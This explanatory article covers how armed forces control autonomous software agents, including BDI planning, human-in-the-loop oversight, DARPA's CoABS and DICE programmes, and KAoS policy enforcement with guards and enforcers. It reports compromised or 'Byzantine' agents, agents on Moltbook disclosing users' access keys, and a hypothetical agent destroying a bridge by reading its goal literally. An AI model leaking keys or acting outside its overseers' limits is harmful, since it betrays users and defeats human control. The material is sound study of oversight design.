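# Controlling the Behaviour of Autonomous Agents in Military Use

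## What is an autonomous agent, and what does it mean to control one?

An autonomous agent is a computer program, or a machine run by one, that chooses its own actions to pursue goals people have given it. Armed forces have experimented with such agents since the early 1990s. The early ones acted as pilots in simulated air battles. Later ones plan supplies, help staff officers, steer small aircraft and, in some cases, form part of a weapon. Anyone who gives an agent a task gives up some say over how it is done, and researchers who build agents have argued since the 1990s that armed forces must be able to constrain what an agent does before they can field it. The computer scientists, engineers, officers and lawyers who discuss this do not always mean the same things by "agent", "autonomy" or "control".

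### Agents and automation

*Intelligent Agents*, by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, defines an agent as any computer system that can act in its environment on its own, without a person or another system intervening, to meet its design objectives. The agent senses its surroundings, chooses an available action, carries it out and senses again. It has only partial influence over its surroundings, so the same action can work one day and fail the next. The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off by two simple rules.

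Wooldridge reserves the term "intelligent agent" for a system that responds in time to changes around it, takes the initiative in pursuing its goals, and interacts with other agents or people when its goals require it. An ordinary computer procedure also pursues a goal, in the sense that its programmer wrote it to achieve something, but the programmer assumed that conditions would not change while it ran and that the goal would stay worth achieving. An agent has to detect when either assumption fails, without reacting to so many changes that it never finishes anything. Wooldridge considers striking this balance an unsolved design problem.

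Defence engineers tend to set a higher threshold for calling a machine autonomous. Pilling (2015), in *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, a review for Australia's defence science organisation, sorts machines by how much uncertainty they must handle. A traffic light on a timed loop is automatic because its few inputs lead to outputs that the designer fixed in advance. An autopilot is an automation, which handles more complicated inputs whose range and meaning the designer still knows. When a reading falls outside that range, the autopilot typically disengages and returns control to the pilot. An autonomous system has to keep operating even when it receives inputs nobody foresaw. Its designers cannot fully predict its outputs, and it works towards a goal over many steps without fresh instructions. A land mine is therefore near the automatic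 end of Pilling's scale, since it does not advance towards any goal. Pilling admits to reserving the word "autonomous" for systems that engineers do not yet know how to build on demand, so the boundary will move as engineering improves.

In *Secret Agent Man*, published in War on the Rocks, Adam Elkus found at least four meanings of "autonomy" in use, from a program that weighs alternatives to one that merely runs unattended. He concluded that the word had come to cover everything from a thermostat to an advanced mobile robot. Elkus preferred to ask how much authority people delegate to a program and what they trust it to do with that authority. The most important distinction for control is between a fixed script, in which the programmer specifies the action, and an agent, which chooses among options as conditions change. People specify the agent's goal and the options.

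### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Much of the early military work used a design called belief-desire-intention (BDI), which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains why a program in a changing world needs all three parts. Its sensors show only part of the world at any moment, so it must store its best current picture as beliefs. It has several objectives, which may conflict, so it must keep track of them and their priorities as desires. The world may change while the program is calculating the best action, so it can't recalculate at every step, but the world may also change while it acts, so it can't follow a course to the end regardless. It therefore stores the course it has adopted as an intention and reconsiders only when something significant happens. Beliefs, desires and intentions are all data structures,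 and a belief can be as simple as an entry in a database.

Suppose a surveillance drone has orders to photograph three bridges and return. Its beliefs include its position, the wind and that it has 100 minutes of fuel. Its desires are to photograph all three bridges and to land with 15 minutes of fuel in reserve. Its designers have also given it a library of plans. In Rao and Georgeff's scheme, each plan has a trigger (the event that prompts the agent to consider it), a precondition (what must be true for the plan to be usable) and a body (the steps to carry out). A new order triggers the plan for the full circuit, whose precondition is enough fuel for the circuit plus the reserve. The circuit takes 80 minutes, so the drone has enough fuel and adopts the plan.

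Over the second bridge, the drone has 50 minutes of fuel left, but a headwind has raised the time it needs to photograph the third bridge and fly home to 45 minutes. That would leave five minutes of fuel, not 15. A low-fuel event enters the program's queue. The program looks up the plans that this event triggers, checks their preconditions and finds two it could use: flying straight home, which takes 25 minutes, or landing at a nearer strip. It selects the flight home, adds it to its intentions and carries out the first step, a turn. Then it takes in any new events, drops the goals it has achieved or can no longer achieve (here, the third photograph), and begins the cycle again. The drone turns back without a human order at that moment because it is following a plan that a person wrote.

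Designers choose how readily an agent gives up a plan. Rao and Georgeff describe a "blindly committed" agent, which rejects any new belief that conflicts with its commitments and so would fly on to the third bridge. Wooldridge recounts experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff that varied how fast the agent's world changed. When change was slow, bold agents, which never stopped to reconsider, did well against cautious ones, which wasted time reconsidering. When change was fast, the cautious agents tended to do better. A real system usually needs something in between. In an air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff describe, then on trial at Sydney airport, the agent that set the landing order kept to it, even if the wind shifted, until every aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer make its slot.

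A BDI agent can compose or learn new plans while it runs, or it can use only plans that programmers wrote beforehand. Lucas and Goss (1999), in *The Potential for Intelligent Software Agents in Defence Simulation*, recommend such "pre-compiled" plans as a way to ensure predictable behaviour under critical conditions. Because the library of plans is finite, engineers can read and test each one, though they still cannot be certain which plan the agent will select, or when. Pre-compiled plans are also fast. Rao and Georgeff point out that a program that chooses each action by logical proof may take an unlimited time, which makes it unsuitable for use in the air. However, Lucas and Goss offer no measurements of predictability, and Lucas's company sold JACK, a software kit for building BDI agents. A library also may not cover every situation. As Elkus observed in War on the Rocks, a program that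 weighs options against a goal may calculate that the best action is one its owners would hate, but a program confined to its script may do even worse in a situation its designer never imagined.

### Several agents at once

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that each make their own choices but affect one another, usually by exchanging messages over a network. The agents can work for different parties. Pilling notes that this suits coalition operations, where each nation has its own aims, and dealings with contractors and aid organisations, whose aims may directly oppose the military's. Designers can also test and replace agents one at a time, put each close to the data it uses, and avoid relying on a central computer whose loss would stop the whole system.

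A team needs a shared goal as well as coordination. Lucas and Goss borrow an example from the researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in which drivers in traffic coordinate through signals and road rules, while drivers in a convoy share a goal and have to collaborate to reach it. Agents that work as a team need some shared representation of what the group is trying to do. Teamwork plans that programmers fix in advance tend to break down because they are inflexible and do not anticipate some situations.

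Limiting what each agent may do does not guarantee control of the group. Suppose two drones watch the same valley, and each may return to base when its fuel runs low. If both leave at once, the valley is unwatched even though each drone obeyed its own rule. A rule that one drone must always stay applies to the pair, and neither drone can follow it without information about the other.

### What armed forces use agents for

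Simulation was an early military use of agents. Lucas and Goss describe SWARMM, an Australian air-combat simulation of the 1990s and, by their account, the first application to put BDI agents into teams. Armed forces use simulations of this kind to decide what equipment to buy, to try out command arrangements and to train people. Trainees using the older software soon learned to predict what it would do and stopped practising their skills, so agents were useful as more varied opponents. They were also easier to alter. Rao and Georgeff report that replacing the older rules, written in FORTRAN, with plans in one air-combat simulation cut the time needed to change a tactic from two months to less than a day. Rao and Murray (1994), in *Multi-Agent Mental-State Recognition and its Application to Air-Combat Modelling*, later devised methods for one agent to work out another's plans from its behaviour.

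DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded Ultralog, a multi-agent logistics system that drew up supply plans, monitored their execution and replanned. Its designers had to keep the loss of capability under 20 per cent and the loss of performance under 30 per cent while an attacker disabled up to 45 per cent of the computing power, memory and network capacity. Pilling reports that the project met that target in its final year. Ultralog never went into operational use, and Pilling could not establish why.

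Agents for office work now far outnumber all other military agents that have been publicly counted. In less than five weeks up to mid-April 2026, US military and civilian defence staff built more than 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, an official told Breaking Defense (2026). These semi-autonomous tools handle data and automate online tasks, using a large language model rather than a library of hand-written plans. By September, some 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used the platform, and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

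Command support is closer to the fighting. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on one such tool and on continuing worries about how to govern software agents. The US Department of War has a priority project called Agent Network, which covers work from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. A strike may depend on what such software recommends, even though the software is not itself a weapon. In cyber defence, an agent might watch a network and cut off a machine that shows signs of intrusion, because waiting for a person to act can mean losing the network.

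Aircraft flown by agents need not be armed either. Nichols, in Flight Daily News, described a flight in Australia in which Lucas's company used agent software on a handheld computer to guide a 5 kg drone. The software chose the route using live flight and weather data, and had contingency plans for events such as a lost radio link or poor visibility at landing. The company, which sells the software, claimed this was the world's first truly autonomous flight under an intelligent agent.

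Weapons are the smallest and most contested group of autonomous military agents. Pilling's review separates the freedom to select a target from the freedom to fire. A fully autonomous weapon would have both, while a missile that homes in on a type of radar its makers programmed it to recognise has only the freedom to fire.

### Before, during and after

In Australian military doctrine, as Pilling quotes it, control is the authority a commander exercises over part of what subordinate organisations do. When applied to software, the word means different things at different times.

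Before an agent starts work, people can set limits. They can leave certain plans out of its library, draw a boundary on the map that the drone may not cross, or write rules for separate software to enforce. While the agent runs, they can intervene by approving or refusing an action, changing the goal, or ordering the drone home. Afterwards, a person can be answerable, which means explaining what the agent did and accepting the consequences, since the agent cannot do this itself. Answerability depends heavily on records, and Pilling recommends something like an aircraft's black box, which would log an agent's decisions and what led up to them against a common clock. If the log shows that the drone turned back but omits its estimate of the wind, no one can tell whether the fault lay in the sensor, the plan or the order.

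An agent can be under control in one of these ways but not in another. A torpedo that steers itself after launch may have strict limits and a clearly responsible captain but be impossible to recall. A drone that an operator can redirect at any second may keep no usable record.

The common phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe how a person can intervene in an agent's loop, its cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the cycle stops before significant actions until a person approves them; in weapons these are usually the decisions to target, engage or fire. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and is supposed to countermand anything inappropriate. With the human out of the loop, nobody oversees the agent's decisions.

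The phrases apply to particular functions more than to whole machines. One aircraft may hold its altitude with no oversight, choose its route while an operator watches, and release a weapon only with approval. The planned arrangement also does not always hold in operation. If the radio link to the surveillance drone fails and the drone needs approval to turn home, it will keep circling and burning fuel unless the designers have provided a fallback. If the design only relies on someone watching, the drone will turn home on time, but nobody will be able to stop it.

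## Why is control treated as a condition of military deployment?

A commander who launches a drone that nobody can recall depends entirely on the limits people set before take-off. Agent researchers concluded from cases like this that armed forces should not field an autonomous agent unless they can bound its behaviour, and predicted that in practice they would not. The recommendation rests on an argument about risk and law, but the prediction has turned out to be at least partly wrong.

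### A research programme on control

DARPA ran a programme on the problem, Control of Agent-Based Systems (CoABS), from about 1997 to 2002. The aim was to find ways to control, coordinate and manage large systems of software agents safely, according to *Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) & DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML)* by the programme's manager, Hendler (2000). The agents would accept loosely worded tasks, solve simple problems alone, help with hard ones and act on the user's behalf. Hendler saw no adequate algorithm, policy or mechanism for stopping a large and mixed set of agents from behaving dangerously or chaotically on a network. Hendler listed the possible harms as clogged networks, wasted resources, poor performance, system shutdowns and security holes. The worry then was mostly about software bringing down a command system, and much less about machines killing the wrong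 people.

By the programme's final year, control had become part of a wider plan. *The DARPA Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) Program* (Schmorrow, 2002) described the goal as interoperability between agents and older military systems built by different people. DARPA was paying for a "grid" that connected existing systems to agents, for common standards, and for control strategies that would work for anything from a small team to thousands of agents. These strategies were also supposed to guarantee agents' behaviour over unreliable networks, but Schmorrow reported no results on this. DARPA hoped to pass the technology to Navy, Air Force and Army programmes.

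DARPA has since returned to the same problem. *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (Jha, 2026) presents a three-year programme to build collectives of AI agents that can carry out long missions in contested environments "while remaining under control". The programme's draft targets start at 500 agents and rise to 100,000.

### How the argument runs

Agents are useful because nobody has to watch them all the time. The survey *Multi-Agent Systems in Defense and Security* describes a CoABS project in which six people playing military officers controlled more than 100 agents in a simulation of the US relief effort after Hurricane Mitch. If every agent had asked for approval once a minute, each officer, with about 17 agents, would have had to rule on a request every three or four seconds, which would have cancelled the benefit of using agents.

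In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues called the intelligence of software agents "both a boon and a danger". The group, which developed KAoS, software that enforces rules on agents from outside, argued that an agent working without constant supervision can do things ordinary software cannot, but that a buggy or malicious one can do severe damage before anyone notices. Having many agents makes this worse. Jha cites research in which attackers compromised a single agent and the corruption spread through the whole system.

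Civilian engineers face this risk too, but they can often estimate how frequently a part will fail by chance. In war, an opponent looks for weaknesses and tries to trigger a failure at the worst moment. Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues (2001), in *Software Agents as Facilitators of Coherent Coalition Operations*, listed hostile agents among the main types that a command network would contain. They also wanted control over "semi-trusted" software from coalition partners. In their fictional experimental scenario, a UN force plans to bomb a strip of land between two armies to keep them apart. One of those armies belongs to the country hosting the force, and it supplies false reports to move the bombing elsewhere. An agent that combined those reports exactly as designed would still help put the bombs in the wrong place. DICE's draft targets for its second phase require the collective to recover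 while 20 per cent of its agents are "Byzantine", meaning they may send false information or send different information to different partners.

Some of the resulting harm is permanent, because nobody can take back a dropped bomb or a leaked secret. In *Information Security Implications of Autonomous Systems*, Hayat, Reeve and colleagues imagine a drone returning from a sensitive reconnaissance flight. Another drone asks it where the enemy is and what friendly forces plan to do next. If the first drone answers an impostor, its owners cannot recover the information or punish anyone. For this reason, Bradshaw and colleagues wanted rules that block harmful actions in advance wherever possible, rather than penalties afterwards.

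Commanders' legal responsibility is another reason to require control. In the coalition that Allsopp and colleagues modelled, legal lines of authority and accountability run from the top of the command structure to the fighting units. Commanders delegate authority over subordinate headquarters but remain responsible for how those headquarters perform. International law also holds commanders liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent them. That doctrine was written for human subordinates, and how it applies to software is less settled. But a program cannot stand trial, so any blame for what it does has to fall on people, and the commander who chose to use it is an obvious candidate.

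Commanders will therefore refuse to delegate to an agent whose behaviour they cannot limit. Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that agents would not be widely accepted in any serious application without reassurance and trust. To earn that trust, they wanted to guarantee, as far as possible, that explicit and enforceable rules could always limit an agent's autonomy, and that people could keep adjusting those rules.

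This last step is the weakest. The premises show that an unbounded agent is risky, but a commander also has to consider the risk of doing without it. A unit that will lose its network within seconds might reasonably switch on a cyber-defence agent that nobody has fully tested. The argument supports a strict rule only if the possible damage is always worse than the loss the agent might prevent. That is plausible for an agent that can release weapons near civilians, but much less so for one that sorts supply requests.

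### What the researchers asked for

*Autonomous Agents and Multi-agent Systems (AAMAS) for the Military* (Ghanea-Hercock, Beautement and colleagues, 2006), a discussion paper first presented in 2005, applied this reasoning to armed forces. Beautement and Allsopp had both worked on the coalition study for Britain's defence research agency. The paper lists what military users need from agent research and contains no experiment. It starts from the view that military life is full of uncertainty and sudden, disruptive change, in which the people making decisions need help to understand what is happening and think through what might happen next. The paper describes the military uptake of agents as disappointing, given that need.

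One requirement is that a person be able to intervene at any time. To do this, the person must be able to see what the agent is doing and why, and the agent must be able to stop partway through a plan without causing new problems. Suppose a logistics agent is moving fuel between two depots and has already removed it from the first depot's account. If an officer stops the agent before it adds the fuel to the second depot's account, the fuel is missing from both. Designers therefore need to give the agent a safe way to stop at every point in every plan. Intervention also requires a working communications link, which an enemy will try to jam.

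The paper also calls for verification to continue while the agents run. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and engineers normally do most of it before use. With several agents, the number of cases quickly becomes unmanageable. Twenty agents with ten plans each can be in 10<sup>20</sup> different combinations of plans, even before counting the states of the world around them. A check at run time only has to examine the combination that occurs, and it also covers agents that join the group after testing. However, it can control the agents only if it comes early enough for a person or another system to stop the action, for example by detecting a forbidden strike before the missile is launched.

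### Can control do harm?

The same discussion paper also warns that an opponent can exploit predictable behaviour, which complicates the paper's own demands. Allsopp and colleagues had already listed unpredictability among a commander's advantages, because it confuses the other side. If an enemy learns that a surveillance drone always turns for home with the same amount of fuel left, it can work out when the drone must leave and wait until then to move its vehicles across the bridge.

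This is a reason to choose an agent's limits carefully, not to remove them. A rule can forbid the drone to cross a line on the map but leave its route and timing inside that line open, or even random. Its owners would then know where it cannot go without the enemy knowing where it is. But an enemy can learn a firm limit too. If a drone never flies within a kilometre of a hospital, an enemy who notices will park beside the hospital. The owners may have good legal and moral reasons to keep the rule anyway.

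The other warning, which is harder to deal with, is that programming a whole group's behaviour from the top down does not work. Group behaviour comes out of many local interactions, and the journal editorial *Agent-Based Technologies in Defense and Security* notes that the results can be surprising even in simulated combat. Adding rules for the group therefore does not solve the problem shown by the drones in the previous section's valley, where rules for each agent did not ensure good behaviour by the group. Some designers have stopped trying to dictate group behaviour. The makers of the RETSINA system at Carnegie Mellon University held that coordination should emerge from the relations between agents, and they built services that help agents interact but do not manage them.

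Jha's programme tries to combine the two approaches. Agents would exchange messages to divide up a mission without a central planner, and a controller inside each agent would keep it to its role. Jha argues that central control slows adaptation and does not scale, but that a collective with no outside control will drift away from its mission. The evidence for that drift is thin and comes largely from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents disclosed their users' access keys. According to figures Jha cites, people had influenced about 55 per cent of the active agents there, and only about 15 per cent were acting autonomously, so it is hard to tell what the agents would have done alone.

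The programme's targets also show how much harder control becomes in large groups. In the first phase, the programme allows the time a collective needs to recover from failures to grow with the square of the number of agents. Going from 500 agents to 100,000 would then make recovery 40,000 times slower. The final phase requires recovery time to grow only in proportion to the number of agents, which would make recovery 200 times slower for the same increase. Jha also acknowledges that the controller inside each agent has to constrain it without removing its ability to find new courses of action, which the mission may depend on.

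The objection that control causes delay has influenced policy the most. The US Department of War issued three memoranda on AI on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the strategy memorandum, which tells commanders to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between what an AI system does and what its owners want. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the policy treats safeguards as liabilities and measures success by the rate of adoption without considering reliability or performance.

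"Speed" has two meanings in this debate. In the memorandum, it mainly means how quickly the department adopts and improves AI. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, Annett means how quickly forces decide and act, and expects the advantage of acting faster to push multinational norms aside. Controls affect these two kinds of speed differently, so the claim that control reduces speed is true of some controls and nearly false of others. Months of testing delay adoption but do not slow the agent once it is in use. Requiring a person to approve every action slows the agent in combat, though the agent may reach the field sooner because the approval makes up for missing tests. A limit built into the agent might slow it by a few milliseconds.

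Crude control can also defeat its own purpose. Hayat and colleagues point out that machines without a fine-grained way to judge what to share will share either everything, which gives away secrets, or nothing, which makes the operation ineffective. They propose letting each machine release only what the other machine's role, place and time justify, and only if the risk at that moment is below a set threshold.

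### Mission command

Armed forces faced a version of this problem long before they had software. A general cannot direct every platoon, and a platoon that waits for orders misses opportunities. Many armies deal with this through mission command, which Allsopp and colleagues described as stating clearly what an operation is meant to achieve, then delegating control authority so that subordinates have room for initiative. They thought software agents suited this more decentralised way of working, provided that human decisions stayed primary.

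Control does not require constant supervision. Under mission command, a commander sets the purpose and the limits but leaves the method to subordinates, which avoids much of the delay and predictability that constant supervision would cause. An agent with a goal, a boundary on the map and a list of forbidden actions is in roughly the same position as those subordinates.

People bring a great deal to mission command that isn't in their orders. Suppose a commander tells a captain to stop the enemy using a bridge. The captain knows that the army plans to cross the same bridge next week, or at least knows to ask, and so blocks it without destroying it. An agent with the same instruction and explosives may blow it up, because that satisfies the goal as stated. The captain has also trained with the commander, knows the law and can go to prison for breaking it. Allsopp and colleagues called shared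 understanding a key enabler of this style of command, but an agent's understanding has to come from what its designers and users have made explicit. The commander therefore has to spell out more limits for software, including ones that no human subordinate would need to hear.

Hayat and colleagues expected armed forces to begin much more cautiously. In the near term, they thought machines would work under the direct control of human commanders on specific, tightly constrained tasks, which is closer to detailed orders than to mission command. They expected machines to move to other levels of the command structure only as they became more advanced.

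### Does lack of control explain slow uptake?

Better control may not be enough to bring agents into wider military use, because it is only one of several obstacles. Besides poor control, Ghanea-Hercock and colleagues blamed the difficulty of integrating agents with existing systems, problems of scale, military procurement, and a shortage of case studies that would show a buyer what agents can do. The editorial in *Agent-Based Technologies in Defense and Security* lists the need for robust ways to control agents' behaviour alongside the lack of standard vocabularies, the difficulty of fitting agents into large existing simulations, and the challenge of proving to the military that agents are useful and reliable. CoABS spent much of its effort on integration, and the logistics system Ultralog never entered service even though it had met its targets.

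The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) is the best evidence that fear of uncontrollable machines was not the main reason the US armed services underused some autonomous functions. The board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, found that the services were making too little use of functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing, navigation between set points, path planning, and automatic return to base when communications fail. These are among the most predictable autonomous functions, and the last is itself a safeguard. The board blamed poor design, uncoordinated research by the services, and deployments so urgent that nobody had time to work out training or tactics.

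The task force's chairmen listed operators' doubts that a system would work as intended among the barriers to deployment. In a 2016 study, the Defense Science Board called both for building trust in autonomous systems and for making them more trustworthy. These are separate problems, since operators can distrust a reliable machine or rely on an unreliable one. Werner Dahm, when he was the US Air Force's chief scientist, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that nobody yet had a way to verify and validate "highly adaptable, highly autonomous systems". He named establishing trust in autonomy as the highest priority for extra research money.

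None of these sources measured how much each cause contributed. Most likely, lack of control held back the adaptable agents envisaged in CoABS, while ordinary problems of design, money and organisation held back simpler ones.

### Fielding without the assurance

Armed forces have also deployed systems without meeting the researchers' conditions. The Defense Science Board reported that wartime needs had led the US military to rush most of its unmanned systems to the front with inadequate support, training and plans for their use. Troops then used them in ways their engineers had not foreseen. This shows that urgent need can override the demand for preparation, but it is only partial evidence against the prediction that commanders will refuse, because people flew many of those aircraft by remote control.

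Software agents are a clearer case. In spring 2026, about 3,000 of them a day were built on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. At that pace, engineers can hardly have verified each one as the researchers of 2005 wanted. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, believes the department has historically deployed too little AI and wants it integrated rapidly throughout the workforce. They also describe plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks.

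The spread of these agents shows that armed forces will field some agents whose behaviour they cannot fully bound. But most of them do office work, where a person can often catch a mistake before it does lasting harm, so their use reveals little about whether commanders would accept the same uncertainty in a weapon. The absence of a known disaster is also weak evidence, because when the Defense Science Board reviewed unmanned systems in 2012, most of the experience with them came from places where the United States controlled the air and nobody was seriously trying to jam, hack or shoot them down.

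## How can rules be imposed on software agents from outside?

The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida developed KAoS (Knowledgeable Agent-oriented System), the rule-enforcing software mentioned in the previous section, with funding from DARPA and NASA. KAoS operates between an agent and the computer or network it uses. When the agent attempts an action that a rule covers, KAoS checks the rule and either allows or blocks the action. Programmers do not have to write the rules into the agent, and administrators can change them while the agent is running.

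### Norms and policies

An authority can impose rules on software agents through policies, which differ from the norms that agents adopt. In most systems that use norms, according to Bradshaw and colleagues, designers fix the norms before the agents run, or each agent learns and adopts them through its own reasoning. Rewards and penalties then encourage the agents to comply. Administrators can introduce or withdraw policies, by contrast, at any time. Policies also bind agents that have not agreed to them and may not know they exist, and wherever possible the system blocks a forbidden action before it happens.

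Suppose a reconnaissance drone keeps entering airspace reserved for helicopters. Under a norm, the helicopter unit might stop sharing its weather data with the drone, and a drone able to weigh that loss would change its routes. A policy would instead use separate software to block the drone's first command to cross the boundary. The policy is safer if the drone's software is faulty, because a faulty agent may not respond to penalties at all, or if the software belongs to an opponent, who may be willing to accept the penalty.

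However, an agent that does not know about a rule cannot plan around it. The drone might fly for half an hour towards the closed airspace and then have to turn back because it cannot enter. KAoS therefore lets agents ask which policies apply to them. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control* that a robot with this information can leave forbidden options out of its plans. But a hostile agent could use the same information to look for gaps in the rules, so KAoS can also restrict who may read them.

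### What a rule contains

Software can only enforce a rule whose terms it can recognise. KAoS therefore uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. Its basic ontology had about 80 classes and 40 properties in 2003, covering actors, actions, groups, places, computing resources and policies. Developers add terms for each application. The software can draw simple inferences from the ontology, so if a submarine report is listed as a kind of message, a rule about messages also covers submarine reports.

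Classes also save administrators from writing the same rule many times. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring robots to give a warning before they move. The rule applies to any robot that joins later, and each robot can follow it in its own way, by beeping or flashing its lights.

Administrators sort agents into domains, which are named groups with their own policies. A domain can be a headquarters, a nation's forces or a team formed for a single afternoon. Domains can be nested, and an agent can belong to several if policy allows. An administrator can list a domain's members one by one or define them by a shared property, such as the computer they run on. A component called the domain manager controls which agents may join and keeps the domain's policies consistent.

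A policy is either an authorisation, which permits or forbids an action, or an obligation, which requires an action or waives that requirement. Every policy names the class of actions it controls and carries a priority, the time of its last update and the place where the system should enforce it. Administrators choose all this from menus, and the software generates the code.

### When two rules conflict

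Bradshaw and colleagues work through an example from a fictional war, in which a country called Arabello joins a coalition hunting an enemy's submarines. Arabello has a network of underwater sensors and an intelligence agent that can report what they detect. Arabello wants to share what it knows about enemy submarines but nothing about its own ships.

Arabello's headquarters issues a prohibition, P1, which forbids every agent in its domain from sending messages to anyone outside it. Its administrators then add a higher-priority permission, P4, which allows the intelligence agent to send messages to members of the coalition's domain if a filter recognises the content as a report on an enemy submarine. The two rules conflict because P1 forbids the messages that P4 is meant to allow.

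KAoS checks for three kinds of contradiction: an action that is both permitted and forbidden, one that is both required and not required, and one that is required but forbidden. It sorts all policies by precedence and compares each with every policy below it. Two policies conflict if they are of opposing types and the actions they control overlap. To test for overlap, KAoS uses a theorem prover, a program that draws logical conclusions. KAoS can find conflicts even if one policy covers a whole headquarters and the other a single agent.

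When two KAoS policies conflict, the one with the higher priority number takes precedence, and if the numbers are equal, the more recent one does. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, consider this intuitive, but it lets a hastily added permission override an older safety rule with the same number. The number also doesn't show whether the person who chose it had the right to do so, which matters in a coalition where no single country controls the chain of command. The developers planned to let precedence depend on the authority of whoever imposed the rule.

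KAoS does not simply delete the losing rule, since that would leave Arabello's other agents free to send anything to anyone. Instead, it removes only the part that conflicts, a step its developers call harmonisation. Each rule covers a set of combinations of sender, recipient and content. Let P1 cover the senders S, recipients R and contents C, and let P4 cover the smaller sets s, r and c inside them. What remains of P1 after P4 has taken its share is

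(S without s) × R × C, plus s × (R without r) × C, plus s × r × (C without c).

The sign × means every combination of members of the sets. Each of the three terms becomes a new, narrower prohibition. The full method also compares the actions, but here both rules concern sending messages, so that comparison adds no further prohibition.

This example uses invented numbers to check the result. Suppose Arabello's headquarters has ten agents, including the intelligence agent, and there are 30 agents outside it, 20 of them in the coalition's domain. Each message either passes or fails the filter. P1 then covers 10 × 30 × 2 = 600 combinations, which the new rules divide as follows.

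| Rule | Sender | Recipient | Content | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4 permits | Intelligence agent | Coalition agents | Passes the filter | 20 |
| P1-H1 forbids | The nine other agents | Anyone outside Arabello | Anything | 540 |
| P1-H3 forbids | Intelligence agent | Outsiders not in the coalition | Anything | 20 |
| P1-H4 forbids | Intelligence agent | Coalition agents | Fails the filter | 20 |

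The four rules cover all 600 combinations without overlapping. The new prohibitions inherit P1's priority, and KAoS keeps a link to P1 so that it can restore P1 if Arabello withdraws P4. An administrator approves the result before it takes effect.

KAoS resolves conflicts between rules before it sends them out, so the components that enforce the rules don't have to do so each time an agent acts. The developers found that the whole process took a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer of the time. Entering each new rule in the theorem prover's database took about ten times as long, for reasons they did not fully understand, so they later bypassed that step.

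### When no rule applies

An agent may attempt something that no policy mentions, and the system must still either allow or block it. An administrator therefore gives each domain one of two defaults. Under the permissive default, which Bradshaw and colleagues call a "democracy", agents may do anything that no policy forbids. Under the restrictive default, which they call a "tyranny", agents may do only what a policy permits.

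The coalition in the example has the permissive default, so Arabello needs P1. If Arabello had chosen the restrictive default for its own domain, P4 alone would have been enough, and there would have been no conflict. But its agents would then have needed explicit permission for everything else, including messages to one another.

If an administrator overlooks a case, a restrictive default usually stops the agent from doing something useful, while a permissive default may let it do something harmful. The restrictive default therefore seems better for actions nobody can undo, such as releasing a weapon or disclosing a secret. For planning and searching for information, however, it could remove much of the reason for using an agent, which is the agent's ability to respond to situations its owners did not foresee. If an agent belongs to two domains with opposite defaults, KAoS applies the default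 of the domain with the higher priority.

Incomplete information raises a similar problem. Sometimes KAoS can detect that an agent is sending a message but not what the message contains. Uszok and colleagues chose the cautious option for both kinds of authorisation, so KAoS treats a prohibition as covering the unknown content and a permission as not covering it. An unreadable message from Arabello's intelligence agent to the coalition would therefore fall under P1-H4, and KAoS would block it. Otherwise, the message might match none of the rules, and the permissive default would let it through.

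### From the rule to the blocked action

The domain manager sends finished policies to guards, components that each manage one computing environment, such as a single machine. The guard passes each policy to an enforcer, software that controls one type of action. When an agent tries to send a message, the enforcer intercepts it, identifies the sender, content and recipient, and checks these against its stored policies. It then releases or blocks the message.

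Guards and enforcers keep their own copies of the rules, so they continue to work if they lose contact with the central directory. This is valuable in war, when an enemy is likely to attack the network, but a guard that is cut off will keep applying old rules. If Arabello fell out with the coalition and withdrew P4 while the guard on the intelligence agent's computer was cut off, that guard would keep approving submarine reports. The computer could still send those reports if it had another working connection.

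Protection is strongest when the enforcer is part of the operating system or the virtual machine, the software layer in which an agent's program runs. An enforcer at that level can control any program, however it was written. The Florida institute's Nomads system has such a virtual machine, Aroma, which can limit how much processor time, disk space and network capacity an agent uses, and how fast it uses them. Other enforcers are part of the platform that agents use to find and message each other. On DARPA's agent grid, developers had to change one reference in their code to bring an agent under KAoS. Agents without that change stayed outside the domains and typically received very few permissions.

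Obligations are harder to enforce than prohibitions because software cannot block a failure to act. Suppose a policy requires an agent to report its status every five minutes. If the agent misses a deadline, a monitor can then look for the fault, take away some of the agent's permissions or record the failure for others to see. KAoS can also use an enabler, a component that performs the duty on the agent's behalf, here by querying the agent's status and sending the report. An enabler can't easily take over a duty that depends on the agent's own skills, such as finding a lost patrol. When Uszok and colleagues described KAoS in 2003, it could represent obligations but did not yet enforce them.

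An obligation is easier to enforce when it is attached to another action. If a robot must beep before it moves, the enforcer can in principle block the movement until the robot has beeped, which makes beeping a condition for permission to move.

### The Coalition Agents eXperiment

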